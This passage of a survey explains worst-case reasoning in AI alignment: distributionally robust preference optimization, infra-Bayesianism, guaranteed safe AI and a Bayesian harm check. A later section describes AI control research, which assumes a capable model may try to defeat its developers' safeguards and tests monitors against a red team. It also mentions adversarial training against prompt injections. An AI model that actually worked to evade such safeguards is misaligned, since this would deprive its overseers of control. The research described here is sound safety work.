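Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and β sets the scale. The margin *M* is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(*M*) over the recorded comparisons. The robust version minimizes the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set 𝒫 around them:

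$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[-\log\sigma(M_\theta)\big]$$

Two groups published versions of distributionally robust preference training in early 2025. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) lets an adversary shift a share ρ of the weight from some comparisons to others, in both RLHF and DPO. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two comparisons with the lowest losses get no weight, and the one with the highest loss gets 0.3 instead of 0.1.

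Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use Wasserstein and KL balls around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels. They found the exact min-max problem too hard to solve for a large model, so their Wasserstein method adds a penalty on the loss's steepness, and their KL method uses exponential tilting with a fixed temperature.

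Later methods let the labels change too. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) let the adversary replace the ranking of a prompt's answers with probability ρ. Ten answers have about 3.6 million possible rankings, but the worst one always sorts them from the model's lowest score to its highest. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the recorded ranking has the same order, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the loss for the reversed ranking is 3.72. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 3.72 = 1.02.

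In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) give the adversary separate budgets for changing the groups' shares, shifting the prompts' embeddings and flipping labels. For a single pair of answers, the label part of their loss is the same as Wu and colleagues'.

### Small gains and fragile radii

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from a language model with 2 billion weights. They then measured, on a separate test called RewardBench, how often each reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. The table gives some of the results in percent.

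| Radius ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 66.8 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 42.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

The average gain of 0.6 points is within the noise, since the two standard errors are 0.4 and 0.5. The gain in reasoning is larger, but Mandal and colleagues say it is unclear why robustness should help there. At ρ = 1, a single comparison can take all the weight in its batch, which probably explains the collapse. Robust DPO tolerated larger radii. At a radius of 0.8 it beat ordinary DPO on both outside tests, by 1.4 and 2.4 points, but at 1 it scored 4.7 points lower than ordinary DPO on the first.

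Xu and colleagues report much larger gains for a model with 8 billion weights. With one setting of the KL method, accuracy rose from 62% to 75% on an instruction-following test and from 3% to 22% on a mathematics test, but fell from 44% to 36% on a multi-step reasoning test.

Much of the robust method's reported gain may come from a weak baseline. Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO on differently collected data and got 75% on the instruction test and 20% on the mathematics test, about what the robust method achieved in the earlier study. Their own method raised the instruction score to between 77.5% and 79.6%, depending on its settings, and changed the other five scores by at most 1.4 points.

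Jian and Yang also tested deliberate shifts in groups, prompts and preferences. With all three at once, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.9% for a model with half a billion weights. But on a model twice that size, the Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of only 81.2%, compared with 82.6% for ordinary DPO.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in their robust model's weights shrinks like *n*^(−1/4) with *n* comparisons, compared with *n*^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of 4 times as much. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves that robust methods can match the faster rate under certain conditions. Like the other proofs, this one doesn't cover a real language model, because it assumes a simplified model in which the log-probability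 of an answer depends linearly on the adjustable weights, apart from a normalizing term.

### Raters who disagree

A single average can also hide disagreement among the people who rate the answers. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and others proposed learning a separate reward model for each cluster of raters and training the language model to maximize the expected reward of the worst-off cluster. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes this as a way to stop majority views from overshadowing minority ones. Another 2024 method, by Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and others, applies group DRO to DPO when the developer already knows the groups.

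Rewards are harder to compare across groups than losses, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Preference data therefore cannot determine the constant. Suppose group 1's reward is 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones, and group 2's is the reverse. The policy that maximises the lower of the two groups' average rewards gives each kind of answer half the time, and each group then averages 0.5. A reward model that added 1 to both of group 2's rewards would fit the data equally well, but the best policy would then be to always give short answers. Developers therefore have to fix the constants in some other way, for example by measuring each group's regret relative to its favourite answer.

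A related approach takes the worst case over several reward models for the same raters. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 3 and 3 and another 5, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, but a cautious developer would pick the second because its minimum is higher. This guards against choosing an answer only because one model overrates it. One such proposal protects against a whole class of possible reward functions, but Mandal and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose the class.

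*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) applies DRO to a model that users can steer by giving weights to several goals, such as helpfulness and brevity. Developers usually draw these weights from a fixed distribution during training, which can leave the model weak on difficult combinations of weights. The paper instead trains the model against the worst-case distribution in a family.

### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

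None of these methods can recover a preference that nearly all the raters got wrong. If the raters consistently chose confident answers over correct ones, reweighting their comparisons only changes how much each mistake counts. An ensemble of reward models trained on those comparisons will tend to share the error.

Even an adversary that can flip labels does not help much here. For a pair of answers, the robust loss is −log σ(*M*) + ρ max(*M*, 0). When ρ is between 0 and 1/2, the best margin is

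$$M^*=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

which means the model predicts the recorded preference with probability 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the model learns to prefer the wrong answer with 95% confidence instead of near certainty. For ρ of 1/2 or more, the best margin is zero. It is never negative, so the model can become indifferent but never switches to the right answer.

This robustness is still useful against random errors and overconfidence. But when Jian and Yang deliberately flipped some of the training labels, every method's accuracy fell as the share of flipped labels grew. When the flips were random, a method designed specifically for that kind of error did best.

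### Infra-Bayesianism

Other proposals apply worst-case reasoning to an AI system's beliefs about the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a 2020 series of online posts. It builds on imprecise probability, which deals with beliefs that a single probability distribution cannot express, and it evaluates choices much as maxmin expected utility does.

Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses the problem that an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it may have no hypothesis that describes that world completely. Guarantees for Bayesian learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

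Suppose a machine prints a sequence of digits in which every odd-numbered digit is 0 and the others come from a process too complicated to model. An agent can adopt the hypothesis "the odd-numbered digits are 0", which contains every distribution with that property. If it chooses bets by their worst-case expectation, it will bet on the odd-numbered digits and decline bets on the others, without needing a correct model of the whole sequence.

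Infra-Bayesianism also handles the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin player who plans to name black abandons the plan after learning that the ball is not yellow. An infra-Bayesian player sticks to the plan, because they keep track of how likely that news was under each distribution and what the plan would have won if the ball had been yellow.

If *n* balls are black, the yellow ones contribute 100(60 − *n*)/90 to the expected winnings whichever color the player names. Naming black adds 100*n*/90, so the total is 66.7 for every *n*. Naming red adds 33.3, so the total falls to 33.3 when *n* is 60. Black still has the better worst case, so the player keeps to the plan.

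One criticism is that planning for the worst case under a loose hypothesis makes an agent too cautious. The reply is that the agent considers many hypotheses and can learn that a tighter one holds. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options when each hypothesis only partly specifies the probabilities of their outcomes. For certain classes of hypotheses, she proves an upper bound on how far the agent falls short of the best result that the true hypothesis guarantees.

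This is a direct use of worst-case mathematics, though it draws more on decision theory than on operations research. But a bad choice in one round of such a problem does not affect later rounds, so the result offers little reassurance where a mistake could be irreversible. It also concerns idealized agents, and nobody has shown how to train a large AI system this way.

### Guaranteed safe AI and plausible hypotheses

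In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model leaves open which of several events will happen, the proof has to cover all of them, so those events serve as an uncertainty set.

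The closest precedent for the approach in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" is robust control, where a guarantee also depends on a model and a limit on its error. The paper sets out a research program based on worst-case guarantees, but it proves no theorem about a particular system, and most of the mathematics remains to be done. The approach has still had practical influence. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million program around it, originally led by Dalrymple.

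In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the physical world is too complex to model well enough, and that nobody could measure its initial conditions precisely. A proof would then apply only to a rough approximation of the world. Supporters of formal verification can reply that a model can be imprecise if it errs toward allowing too many outcomes, and that a monitor can switch to a safe backup when events depart from the model's predictions. This reply is convincing for a power grid or a factory, where engineers already have such models, but much weaker for a system that talks to millions of people.

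In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't require a single correct world model. Before an AI system acts, the check searches for a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and pessimistic about the action. It blocks the action if the estimated risk is too high.

One way to define "plausible" uses a property of Bayesian updating. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its starting value. The highest risk among all hypotheses above that threshold is then a bound on the true risk. Suppose three hypotheses started out equally likely, and the evidence has changed their probabilities as follows:

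| Hypothesis | Probability now | Risk of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average risk is about 0.028. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, which excludes hypothesis 3 and gives a bound of 0.2. Lowering δ to 1% reduces the threshold to about 0.003 and raises the bound to 0.9. Requiring more certainty can therefore make the check block nearly everything.

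This proposal uses worst-case reasoning directly and proves its bounds with tools from Bayesian statistics. Its main weakness is that it assumes the true hypothesis is among those considered, an assumption infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid. The developer also needs a reliable definition of harm and a way to compute these probabilities for a realistic number of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues treat turning the theory into a practical safeguard as an open problem.

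### Adversaries without a stated set

Many alignment researchers first encountered worst-case reasoning through machine learning. Paul Christiano's 2018 argument for worst-case guarantees takes its examples from work on adversarial images, certified defences for neural networks and software that verifies them. He describes verification in terms of primal and dual problems, the same duality that gave the lorry problem a finite solution, but he cites none of the robust optimization literature in operations research. Relaxed adversarial training and the search for bad contexts develop his ideas further, and they too appear to draw little on that literature.

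AI control also uses an adversary in this informal way. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assume that a capable model may be trying to defeat its developers' safeguards. The developers choose the safeguards first and a red team then chooses how the model behaves, as in a min-max problem. The developers judge the safeguards by how well they work against the red team's best strategy. But people carry out the inner maximization, so the safeguards can look better than they are if the red team misses a stronger strategy.

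### What AI developers report

The closest production-scale example of min-max training is OpenAI's use of an attacking model, GPT-Red, in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI supports its robustness claims with test results, not with a bound over a stated set of attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar approach at Google DeepMind, which fine-tuned Gemini on attacks found by automated search.

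Other work uses "worst case" to describe a test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's open model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. This resembles the inner maximization in robust optimization, but the paper does not train a safer model against that worst case.

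No large developer appears to have reported training a released model with an explicit distributionally robust objective over preferences, raters or reward models. Companies publish few details of their training, so they may use such methods without saying so. At least some of their researchers know about the methods, since two of Xu and colleagues' co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. But the published experiments use models with at most 8 billion weights, and the gains so far are modest and depend heavily on the radius, so a company has little reason to replace a simpler method that already works.
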